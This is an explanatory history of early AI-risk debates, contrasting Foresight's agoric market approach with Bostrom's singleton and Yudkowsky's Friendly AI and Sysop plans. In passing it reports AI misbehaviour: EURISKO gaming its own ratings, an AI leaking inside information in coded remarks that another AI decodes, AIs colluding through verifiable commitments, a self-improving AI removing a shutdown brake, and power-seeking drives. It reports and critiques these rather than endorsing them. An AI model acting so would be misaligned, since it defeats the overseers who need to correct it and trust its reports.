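# Many Agents or One Friendly AI: The Agoric and Singleton Views in Early AI Risk Debates

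## Who disagreed, about what, and in which terms

The agoric and singleton views are competing views of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and what could keep people safe from it. A small group of mostly American technologists developed both between the late 1980s and 2008. The agoric view is named after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. Its holders expected many AI systems with different owners and purposes, and looked to property rights, trade and secure software to stop any one system from harming the rest. Holders of the singleton view expected one system to gain such a large lead that nothing else could check it, so safety would depend on the goals its builders gave it. The agoric view was centered around the Foresight Institute in California, and the singleton view at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

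### Two institutes and a mailing list

Christine Peterson and the engineer K. Eric Drexler founded Foresight in 1986, according to Foresight Institute's *About*. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, which introduced general readers to molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Foresight's founders wanted people to prepare for that technology. Drexler and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller also explored how software might use markets. Their 1988 chapter "Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems", listed among Drexler's works in EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, describes programs that own resources and trade them at prices. Foresight's board today includes Peterson and Dean Tribble, whose company, Agoric, is named after that idea.

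Many of the people in these debates met on the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s email forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Axios (2025), in *The Future Is Extropian*, counts Miller, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later of the Singularity Institute, among the list's key figures. The list's culture strongly favoured free markets. Max More, its leading voice, told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on self-organisation pointed to "a system without people in the middle". Other members may not have fully shared his philosophy. Hanson (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, guessed that they mostly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future.

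An archive of the list holds about 256,000 messages, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, but the early years are missing. The list began as a paid, members-only service, and nobody archived it at first, as Yudkowsky (1999) learned from an older member in *Re: Nextropians*. Claims about who first had which idea therefore deserve some caution.

Yudkowsky had skipped high school and college. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of that year's Wikipedia entry on the Singularity Institute, he met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the list, and in July 2000 the two founded the institute with Sabine Atkins. Its name refers to the "Singularity", a term the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularized for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow.

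According to MIRI's own history, its founders originally aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and turned to what people now call alignment between 2000 and 2003. But the institute's first stated mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky realised only later that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

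Yudkowsky also changed his mind about who should build it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted in January 2000, he had proposed starting a whole AI industry. After the institute was founded, he added a note that this might be unnecessary. A private research team would design a "seed AI", an AI able to improve its own design, and the institute did not plan to develop it as open source.

The main dates run as follows; most of those from 1996 on are in Timelines.

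- **1986:** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and founds Foresight with Peterson.
- **1988:** Miller and Drexler publish their work on agoric systems.
- **1996:** Yudkowsky, aged 17, writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- **1998:** Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and others argue about the Singularity on the Extropians list.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
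- **2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2004:** In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" he proposes that an AI should act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better.
- **2005:** Bostrom writes "What is a Singleton?", and the Singularity Institute moves from Atlanta to Silicon Valley.
- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, in a long exchange of blog posts, how fast AI would improve and whether it would do so in one place.

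### What both sides took for granted

The two circles' views were much closer to each other than to those of academic AI researchers. People in both circles believed that superhuman AI was possible, that molecular nanotechnology was coming, and that either could end in human extinction. Few AI researchers of the time would have agreed. For *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired report, McCullagh (2001) asked a well-known researcher about Yudkowsky's work and was told, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." The computer scientist Alon Halevy told him that making AI friendly would be relatively easy compared with making it reasonably intelligent at all.

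In May 2000 the Foresight Institute invited 200 people to Palo Alto for a weekend on nanoweapons, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). In the programme, *Engines of Creation 2000*, the organisers promised a transformed world within one to three decades. They rejected the view, common among Vinge's readers, that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond a Singularity.

Members could also bet on the future there. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists the odds as ranges from the highest buyer's offer to the lowest seller's offer. The odds were 65–75% that somebody would win a prize for a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device by 2020, and 25–50% that the world economy would double between 2025 and 2030.

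Yudkowsky's early estimates were more pessimistic. In a passage that appears in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. He was in a hurry to build AI partly because he feared nanotechnology, which Foresight's founders had set out to prepare for.

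The nanotechnology premise has held up worst. No such war has happened, and in 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's molecular assemblers were physically impossible, though Drexler disputed this. This matters because writers on both sides of the debate often assumed that nanotechnology would turn a lead in intelligence into power over the physical world.

### Takeoff and Friendly AI

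"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is "hard" if it takes hours to months, "soft" if it is slower, and "local" if it happens inside one project. Vinge used the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" in a 1998 exchange, part of which survives as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He called betting on the outcome foolish but still ranked the possibilities, putting first a very hard takeoff spread across a fine-grained distributed system. Someone can thus expect rapid change without expecting a single winner, a combination that later summaries of the dispute tend to omit.

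Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" referred, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), to AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however far the systems improve beyond the human level. A designer could not rely on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing falsehoods, since these safeguards would fail as it grew, and the cautious assumption was that nobody could restrain it by force. He disagreed most with the agoric view on this point, because its holders trusted outside restraints. Yet his summary of a good outcome, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", would have pleased most libertarians on the list.

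### Bostrom's singleton

The word "singleton" came from Bostrom, then at Oxford, rather than from either institute. He borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

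Bostrom's examples of a singleton go well beyond AI. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. The oddest example is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents accept the code and can detect and punish breaches, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even without a ruler, if the code's rules are detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

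A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy. A superintelligent singleton might only guarantee security in the background, and people might hardly notice it in daily life.

Bostrom defined a singleton so broadly that the concept is not sharply opposed to the agoric view. A market order in which all agents enforced the same property rules on one another, without exception or any possibility of revolt, would come close to the moral code he counted as a singleton. Both sides could accept a future full of independent agents, but they disagreed over whether those agents would be subject to anything that no coalition of them could overturn. A world without such a thing is called "multipolar", meaning that no single agency can override all the others.

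What all singletons share, Bostrom argues, is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and his case in their favour rests on four of these:

- arms races, including races for nanotechnological weapons;
- a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have used;
- extreme inequality, where one state or group gets a decisive technology first and uses it against the rest (a singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly);
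- evolution towards forms of life that nobody would want, which a singleton could redirect by changing what helps its population survive.

Bostrom weighs this against the chance of a bad singleton. When a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better ideas can come in from abroad. None of these corrections would operate under a bad singleton, so the whole civilisation would go bad with it. A singleton may also bring the cost of extra layers of bureaucracy. Trying to impose one by force on a multipolar world could cause heavy losses, although Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could also cause losses.

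Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies as historical evidence. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a trend towards larger units does not have to end in one unit. He also said that the spread of cryptography, which many Extropians were working on, could make strongly centralised control harder.

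Bostrom's note draws on people from Foresight's own circle. He cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* on how a breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead, Mark Gubrud's Foresight conference paper on arms races, and Hanson on the space race.

### Why "two camps" is a simplification

Hanson fits neither camp well. People remember him as Yudkowsky's opponent, but Bostrom drew an argument for a singleton from Hanson's model of colonists burning up the cosmic commons without one. Hanson was also more than a spokesman for agoric computing. He based his case against a sudden local takeoff on the economics of growth, and he was already making it in 1998.

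That September Hanson criticized a scenario from "Staring into the Singularity" in which computers match human researchers and take two years to double computer speed. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), at which point computing power becomes infinite. Hanson replied that humanity had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect doubling the number of computer researchers next year to halve it. Yudkowsky answered that the scenario only illustrated positive feedback. He thought a real trajectory would include jumps from nanotechnology, quantum computing and better minds, not just faster ones. Neither man's argument depended on whether programs should trade with one another.

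Yudkowsky was a regular at Foresight. In May 2000 he signed a post, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, as a Senior Associate of the institute, which was a paid membership rather than a staff position. That year he gave a talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering, where the audience included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Drexler's doctoral adviser. He spoke at another gathering in 2003. In spring 2001 he invited comments on his draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on Foresight's news site. Drexler, then Foresight's chairman, praised the finished work for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. In 2004 Peterson and Bostrom became the Singularity Institute's first two advisers.

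Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he wanted his institute's guidelines on Friendly AI to become the equivalent of Foresight's guidelines on nanotechnology. Foresight's guidelines barred nanomachines from replicating outside a laboratory and reserved nanotechnology hardware for companies that agreed to the rules.

Some people held parts of both views. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported that the AI developer Ben Goertzel expected a Friendly AI that would grow slowly and keep working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to overdesign for one.

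In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe while everyone else scraped by or died. He argued that the forces involved would be so large that differences between human groups would be negligible, and that a Friendly AI would respect everyone's choices if it respected anyone's.

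## The agoric case for many agents under property rights

Miller and Drexler's agoric work began as a proposal for organising software. In 1988 they published three chapters on it in *The Ecology of Computation*, edited by Bernardo Huberman. They thought computer systems were becoming too large and varied for anyone to plan as a whole. Human societies had faced that problem for thousands of years, and markets with enforceable property rights had coped with it well. Foresight's later argument about AI risk reuses most of this reasoning.

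### Property rights inside a computer

In early programs, any routine could change any data in memory. This worked while one programmer could keep the whole program in mind. In larger programs, one routine would alter data that another relied on, and the program would fail unexpectedly. Programmers responded by building software out of "objects", which hold their own data and interact only by sending messages. No object can read or change another's internal data, a property programmers call encapsulation. An object can be as small as a list or as large as a database.

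In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared encapsulation to property, writing that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights". The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that law gives each person a known range of decisions to make, so that people can count on certain facts and make full use of what they know. Encapsulation gives programmers the same assurance about their objects.

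They wanted to extend those rights from data to processor time and memory, which operating systems still handed out centrally. One common rule gives every running program an equal turn. Under that rule, a program that starts nine copies of itself gets ten turns instead of one, which leaves less time for other programs. In an agoric system, owners would charge for processor time and memory, so the nine copies would have to pay for their turns.

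Charging requires prices, and the agoric view relies heavily on Hayek's argument about them. The knowledge needed to use a resource well is scattered among many people. One person knows that a machine stands idle in the afternoons, and another knows that a certain job could wait a week. No planner could gather all such facts and keep them up to date. But people act on what they know when they buy and sell, and this moves the price. The price therefore reflects how scarce a thing is and how much others value it, so someone who sees only the price can adjust sensibly without knowing the reasons behind it.

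Miller and Drexler applied this to a program's routine choice between storing an answer and recomputing it for each request. The program should store the answer if that costs less than recomputing it for every request. Suppose ten requests arrive each hour and each recomputation costs 2 cents, for a total of 20 cents an hour. If storage costs 15 cents an hour, the program stores the answer. If a large job elsewhere then pushes the price of storage up to 25 cents, the program deletes the answer. This frees memory for the job, even though the program has no information that the job exists.

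Simple programs would bargain poorly, so Miller and Drexler proposed that they delegate bargaining to specialised programs called "business agents". They compared one kind to an estate agent. A program that needs a lookup table would send a request to a table agent, which would hold information on the available designs, their costs and the questions to ask. The agent could later switch its client to a better design. Other programs would buy services anonymously, as restaurant reviewers do, and sell information about the providers' reputations. A newcomer without a reputation could post a cash bond, which it would lose if its work was bad.

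Miller and Drexler left room for central direction within markets. The economist Ronald Coase had asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient. Part of the answer is that advertising, negotiating and keeping accounts all cost something, and people can avoid these costs by working under one management. Miller and Drexler expected small objects to group into "firms" for the same reason, and competition to settle how large the firms became. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". This concedes more than it seems to, because if competition settles the size of firms, the theory alone cannot rule out a single firm that takes in most of the market.

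### An auction for processor time

*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes how a computer could sell its processor time in short slices. If each slice went to the highest bidder, a program that started with too low a bid would never run, because it needs processor time to raise its bid. Drexler and Miller compared this to trying "to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

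They solved it by making bids rise automatically. A program places its bid on one of several "escalators", each of which raises bids at a fixed rate. At the start of every slice, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three programs share a processor. An alarm system's escalator raises its bid by 5 cents per slice, a mail sorter's by 3 cents, and a backup program's by 1 cent. All three bids start at zero one slice before the first auction, and each program's bid restarts at zero after it runs.

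| Slice | Alarm's bid | Sorter's bid | Backup's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Alarm | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Sorter | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Alarm | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Backup | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Sorter | 5 |

The backup program gets its turn in slice 4 even though its bid rises slowest. To guarantee such programs a turn when demand is heavy, Drexler and Miller also capped opening bids, so that rich newcomers could not keep jumping ahead forever. With many bidders and a steady price, a program's share of the processor is roughly its escalator's rate divided by the price. For example, a bid that rises by 5 cents per slice takes four slices to reach a price of 20 cents, so the program runs about a quarter of the time.

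If winners paid their own bids, each bidder would try to guess the next-highest bid and offer slightly more. Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes that reason to guess. If a slice is worth 5 cents to a bidder, its best bid is 5 cents. When the highest rival bid is 3, it pays 3 whether it bids 4 or 5, but a bid of 2 would lose it a slice worth more than the price. If a rival bid 7, a bid of 8 would make it pay 7 for a slice worth 5.

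The rule depends on rivals bidding against each other. In slice 5 the sorter pays 5 cents only because the alarm is also bidding. If the two programs had agreed to take turns, the sorter would have paid nothing, and the price would not have reflected what either needed. Collusion among a few bidders is a familiar problem in human auctions too, and it becomes more serious once the bidders are superhuman.

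### Rent for storage

"Landlord" programs own the storage space, set rents by auction, and evict any object that cannot pay. Frequently used objects pay their rent from the fees they earn. Valuable objects that are hardly ever used, such as a plan for coping with an asteroid impact, charge a retainer to the programs that may need them.

Eviction serves as garbage collection, the programmers' term for clearing out data that no running program needs. It also works in a case where simpler methods fail, when three useless objects sit on three companies' machines and each holds a reference to the next in a circle. Each object looks needed because another refers to it. The companies could find out that the objects are useless by moving them all onto one machine, but that would mean handing private data to a company they may not trust. Under a rent system, nobody has to move or inspect the objects.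 The circle has no outside income, so it runs out of money for rent and its objects are evicted.

Retainers bring a free-rider problem. Suppose an object owes $30 in rent and bills its three clients $10 each. If two of them connect through a middleman, they can pass for one client. The object then sends two bills of $15, so each of the pair pays $7.50 and the third client pays $15. Drexler and Miller proposed treating retainers as investments, with later users paying a surcharge to whoever had paid to keep the object. But setting the surcharge requires an estimate of future use, and clients have reasons to misreport it. Heavy users gain by overstating future use, since that lowers the surcharge, and light users gain by claiming that nobody will use the object.

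They described all these schemes as scaffolding that would be replaced as better schemes evolved. Still, the storage example shows that even a small market among simple programs requires a lot of care.

### Why markets are not like nature

AI researchers had long hoped that evolution might produce more capable systems than anyone could design. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) asked what rules should govern such evolution. Their main tool was the evolutionarily stable strategy, a behavior that no rival can displace once most of a population has adopted it.

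They began with a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Programs met in pairs and repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In a single round, defecting always scores higher, but these games averaged 200 rounds. The winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

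Axelrod also simulated what would happen if high scores meant more offspring. In a population of "suckers", which always cooperate, "con men" that always defect spread quickly. Then the con men run out of suckers, and TIT FOR TAT drives them to extinction. But the outcome depends on the starting mix. A con man could have won the original tournament if it had included enough suckers, and a few scattered TIT FOR TAT players cannot take over a population of con men.

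*Comparative Ecology* extends this reasoning to nature and to markets. Animals must eat other organisms, which do not consent, so natural selection favours better means of attack and defence, which the chapter calls "teeth and armor". Trees similarly waste enormous resources on trunks just to rise above their neighbours, whereas cooperating plants could cover the ground like moss and store the energy as sugar or oil.

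In an ideal market, nobody can take anything by force, so the only way to get something from another party is to offer something that party prefers. Buyers and sellers therefore look for each other, and sellers pay to advertise, whereas prey animals don't try to be found by predators. Sellers in the same industry compete to serve buyers. Fraud remains possible, so buyers need to check what they are getting. Miller and Drexler concluded that the stable strategy in a market is to be "productive and wary". Reputations support this strategy because market rules forbid forging trademarks, while mimicry is common in nature.

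Selection is harsh in both settings, but it rewards different behaviour in each, and this difference depends on the ban on force. *Comparative Ecology* assumes that the software enforces this ban, so that programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". Human markets have police and courts, which catch only some thieves.

A second ingredient is money that participants cannot create. Miller and Drexler illustrated its value with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that evolved its own rules of thumb and gave more processing time to those it rated interesting. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of every other highly rated rule. Lenat dealt with such parasites by shielding some rules from change, which also stopped those rules from improving. Miller and Drexler proposed instead that rules should have to pay one another in a fixed currency.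 A ring of rules that only rewarded one another would bring in no outside money and would run out. People outside the system would supply the money, and their payments would determine what counts as success.

Researchers would now call the EURISKO episode reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A fixed currency prevents programs from making rewards out of nothing, but a program could still deceive a paying customer. *Comparative Ecology* lists fraud among the problems that would remain, along with monopolies, economic slumps and public goods (things that benefit people whether or not they pay). For slumps and monopolies, Miller and Drexler suggested building markets without safeguards and observing what happened. That plan was sensible for the software of 1988 but would be reckless with agents able to overpower the observers.

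### From software design to AI risk

Drexler had connected institutions with AI safety two years before the agoric chapters appeared. In *Engines of Creation* he wrote that examples of "institutions controlling institutions also suggest that AI systems can control AI systems". Courts can restrain a police force even though judges are no stronger than police officers. On this view, people could be safe among powerful AI systems without making each one trustworthy, if the systems had reasons to restrain one another.

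The 1988 work added an account of how a group can be intelligent without having purposes of its own. *Markets and Computation* suggests judging a system's intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve for whoever sets them, and by its speed and efficiency. *Comparative Ecology* describes a box with a window through which someone passes problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish can do little besides turn light into chemical energy. A box with a person inside can solve many more problems, and one with an industrial civilization inside can solve vastly more. By this measure human society is the most intelligent system known, although only its members have goals.

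Nearly thirty years later, in 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* turned this into an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. The paper argued that civilization is already a superintelligence made up of people and machines. It has no utility function, meaning no single scale for ranking outcomes that it tries to maximise, but it does have a "tropism", a word biologists use for the way a plant grows towards light. People usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary exchanges tend to leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Over billions of exchanges, civilization grows roughly in the directions its members prefer.

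Peterson and her co-authors often use the word "imperfectly," with good reason. Two people can agree on a deal that pollutes a third person's air, and someone with nothing to sell has little influence on where civilization grows. But the claim is comparative. Peterson and her co-authors doubt that anyone could design a goal that would serve people better than this process does, or that the world would adopt one. They therefore want AI systems to join civilization as additional participants, with different owners and purposes, and they want people to strengthen civilization's protections against force.

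This lets them avoid a problem that anyone planning a single ruling AI has to solve. Its designers must decide what the AI should want, but philosophers have disagreed about that question for thousands of years, and the technology may arrive before they agree. People in a market never have to settle what everyone should want. Peterson and colleagues recall Karl Popper's complaint that political thinkers spent centuries asking who should rule, when they should have asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and colleagues add that companies and states already count as superintelligences by the box's definition, and that civilization has largely survived many of them at once.

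Peterson and colleagues make this argument even though they agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, and more dangerous. They reply that anyone who can shape what the first superhuman AI does should also be able to stop it from taking over. In their view, those people should use their control to spread the technology among many parties at once, so that no copy could dominate.

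This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument. Giving an AI acceptable goals and arranging a balance of power among many AIs are different engineering problems, and a team might be able to solve only one. If nobody can reliably set the first system's goals, spreading it around the world would produce many systems with the same defect. They would be rivals only if something gave them conflicting interests.

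Drexler's later work gives the agoric side a more practical starting point. Peterson and colleagues cite his proposal to apply very capable AI to particular problems without building a single general agent. Each system would do a specified job, and people would combine the results. Drexler continued in this direction in January 2025 with "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", a post in *AI Prospects* on how people could use entities smarter than themselves without trusting them.

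Peterson and colleagues also borrow from the economics of delegation. Someone who delegates a task to a person or program can choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, limit its access, explain the task well, reward good work and check the results. None of these methods is reliable alone. For example, limiting access does little to stop an agent that profits from misusing the access it needs, but better incentives might. Combining the methods also makes sense when delegating to a single AI, so it does not by itself favour a world of many AIs.

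### A constitution for AI systems

*Gaming the Future*, a book by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, develops the whole case. In Duettmann's (2024) summary, people disagree about values, and artificial minds may want even stranger things. Voluntary cooperation is a reasonable rule under such disagreement because nobody has to accept an exchange that looks harmful to them. The three writers also think history supports the rule, citing long declines in violence and improvements in health and education. They want technology to make agreements easier to reach and keep, and to make force harder to use. AI systems could then join the same arrangement.

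The book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, takes the US Constitution as a model. Its framers had to create an institution far more powerful than any individual and staff it with ambitious people. James Madison wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Above all, the framers wanted to prevent tyranny. They limited each official's powers and set the branches of government against one another instead of giving the government a goal to maximise, and they accepted that the result would be slow.

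Peterson and colleagues call this approach "depessimizing", or avoiding the worst outcomes without trying to reach the best one. It suits AI risk, where the worst outcomes include human extinction and a decent future would be a great success. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar argument in 2015. He said that many AIs stopping occasional bad actors was far more likely than one AI becoming a billion times more powerful than everything else. The book adds that even a credible attempt to build a single dominant AI might provoke rivals into striking first.

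The constitutional analogy supports less than its proponents want, because the framers' design is evidence for dividing authority but much weaker evidence for having no highest authority. The Constitution divided power inside a national government that could enforce its laws across its whole territory. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic, so a worldwide version of the American system could itself be a singleton with good internal checks.

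American history also shows that such checks can leave many people unprotected. Peterson and colleagues credit the Constitution with keeping most of its integrity for 150 years. For more than 70 of those years it coexisted with slavery, and the branches of government checked one another while millions of enslaved people had no standing in any of them. A constitution for AI systems could similarly keep them from robbing one another without protecting humans.

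Some checks in a constitutional state are not written in its constitution. *Liberty by Design* points out that institutions often avoid breaking the law because their employees might refuse to take part. If AI systems replaced those employees, that check would disappear without any change to the written rules. Peterson and colleagues accept the related point that designers of AI institutions have much less experience to draw on than the framers, who knew a long history of human nature and politics.

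### From simple programs to superhuman agents

In 1988, the doubt about agoric systems was whether programs would be clever enough to trade. Miller and Drexler answered it with evidence from laboratory markets, where people who could only make and accept bids, and who knew nothing about one another's preferences, quickly arrived at the prices that economic theory predicts. Spencer Star had achieved similar efficiency with software that followed simple decision rules. Even so, *Markets and Computation* warns that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone".

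That evidence shows a market can work when its participants are less capable than people. The argument about AI risk depends on markets working when some participants are far more capable than people, and neither the 1988 chapters nor the later writings offer comparable experiments for that case. They cite companies and states instead, which can outperform any individual. But companies and states consist of people, who need sleep, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse orders.

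It also becomes much harder to assume that the ban on force will hold. A simple program obeys the rules of its market because the computer makes breaking them impossible. A superhuman agent might find a flaw in the computer, persuade the people who run it, or act through machines in the physical world, where no software rule applies. Foresight Institute accepts that involuntary action is the real danger, and relies on secure software and on defences that monitor one another to prevent it. Its book's claim that people need not worry about what AI systems want depends on preventing such action. The book also says that respect for the rules could break down if one entity grew almost as large as the rest of the world.

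*Comparative Ecology* noted that programs are not people and "are not hurt when they go broke". But a market that includes both people and superhuman AIs could bankrupt the people, so Foresight discusses what humans could still sell and whether everyone should receive property in space.

*Welcome New Players* acknowledges that AI systems may lack the limits on deception that human cooperation relies on. People are fairly bad at hiding their motives, their shame shows, and others refuse to deal with those who break their word. The chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice while holding negative inside information about Microsoft. It was not supposed to reveal this information, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it remarked on clouds on the horizon, which human observers found cryptic. A second AI decoded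 the remark and changed its investment decision.

AI systems might also understand one another better than people understand them. Two programs can read each other's source code and sometimes prove how the other will behave. According to the chapter, Andrew Critch and colleagues found that such programs might cooperate where standard theory expects them not to. People could use such agents to make promises that others can verify. But the chapter warns that AIs might use their stronger commitments to cooperate better than humans can.

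This possibility is the most serious difficulty for Drexler's claim that AI systems can control AI systems. The claim requires AIs that can restrain one another and have reasons to do so. Agents that can make binding agreements in messages people cannot read might profit more by dividing the gains among themselves, like the alarm and the sorter taking turns in the auction. Thousands of separately owned AIs could then act as a single bloc.

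Foresight does not claim to have solved this. It expects that people will have to grow into the right institutions, because nobody can fully design them in advance. Duettmann also concedes that no law guarantees the outcome Foresight hopes for, and that a winner-takes-all arms race could decide the future instead.

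## The Singularity Institute's case for one Friendly AI

Yudkowsky expected and planned for the winner-takes-all race that Duettmann conceded was possible. Between 2000 and 2008, he argued that one powerful mind could prevent catastrophe, worked out what it might do with its power, proposed whose wishes it should serve, and explained why the first such mind would probably be the only one that mattered.

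### Racing nanotechnology to one powerful mind

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one "transhuman" (a mind smarter than any person) with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He defined failure as any event that wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of nanotechnology, although he did not consider these the most likely dates.

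Yudkowsky planned to develop the AI through ordinary business. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Companies would adopt it because it could find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". His guess that AI would be useful for programming has held up well. Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). But Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI would come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, an idea that describes today's language models better than his own design does.

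He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI development, and to evade it if it passed. If necessary, the open-source project would move to Australia or China. Once the seed AI had improved itself far enough, it would "decide what to do next".

### The Transition Guide

In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky called the first successful Friendly AI the "Transition Guide." It would be smart enough to influence the world in ways that no group of people could, and it would have to decide whether to acquire that power and how to use it.

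Yudkowsky thought the power would come quickly, because a fast enough mind could easily develop several powerful technologies. For instance, an AI that worked out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, which would be the first parts of a nanotechnology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, but no such nanotechnology has followed, so solving that problem was not enough by itself. Yudkowsky also thought that greater-than-human intelligence would be enormously powerful even without new material technology.

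He also asked whether power would corrupt an AI. He argued that people tend to abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did so. An AI would have no such ancestors, so he saw no good reason for the Transition Guide not to race towards superintelligence and as much power as it could get. He made this conclusion conditional on power corrupting only humans, a claim he wanted the AI to be able to judge for itself.

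The argument addresses only one reason an AI might seek power, a human-like love of it. Foresight Institute cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested that almost any advanced intelligence would want to keep existing and gain resources, because both help with most goals. An AI could therefore grab power without loving it as humans do. Today's models also learn from human writing, so they are less free of human history than the AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

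Yudkowsky did propose a brake, which he called "controlled ascent". The programmers would count each improvement the AI made to itself. If it normally made 1,000 a day, self-improvement would halt after 50,000 without a programmer's approval, and at 51,000 the system would save its state and shut down. A more mature AI might notice the brake and remove it, so it would also need a reason to cooperate. Its reason would be that too much change without outside guidance might damage its goals. He called the simple counter a makeshift safeguard, and he wanted any pause to be short so that a careless rival could not catch up.

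### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky developed his picture of the post-transition world from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of Egan's characters are uploaded minds living in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of people. The polises coexist peacefully, and Yudkowsky thought Egan had not addressed why.

Suppose each new superintelligence founded its own polis, with its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressive one will eventually turn up and absorb everyone it can reach. Yudkowsky compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears. For example, if each superintelligence has a 2% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred is about 87%. If defence is easier than attack, the peaceful polises survive, but nobody can stop a ruler who creates trillions of people inside a sealed polis and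 tortures them, which Yudkowsky called the problem of the "hell polis".

The card argument assumes that one aggressor can beat all the superintelligences that came before it, or at least their less protected neighbours. Proponents of the agoric view would expect those earlier systems to unite against it. The hell polis is harder for them to answer, because the victims have nothing to trade and no way to reach anyone who might help.

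Yudkowsky thought both problems made it likely that the Transition Guide would set up a "Sysop", short for system operator. It would act as a single operating system for the Solar System, and later for all of human space. He expected events to run in this order:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop, or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop spreads tiny machines across the whole Earth.
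4. Everyone alive gets a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. People could also stay for a while to think about it.

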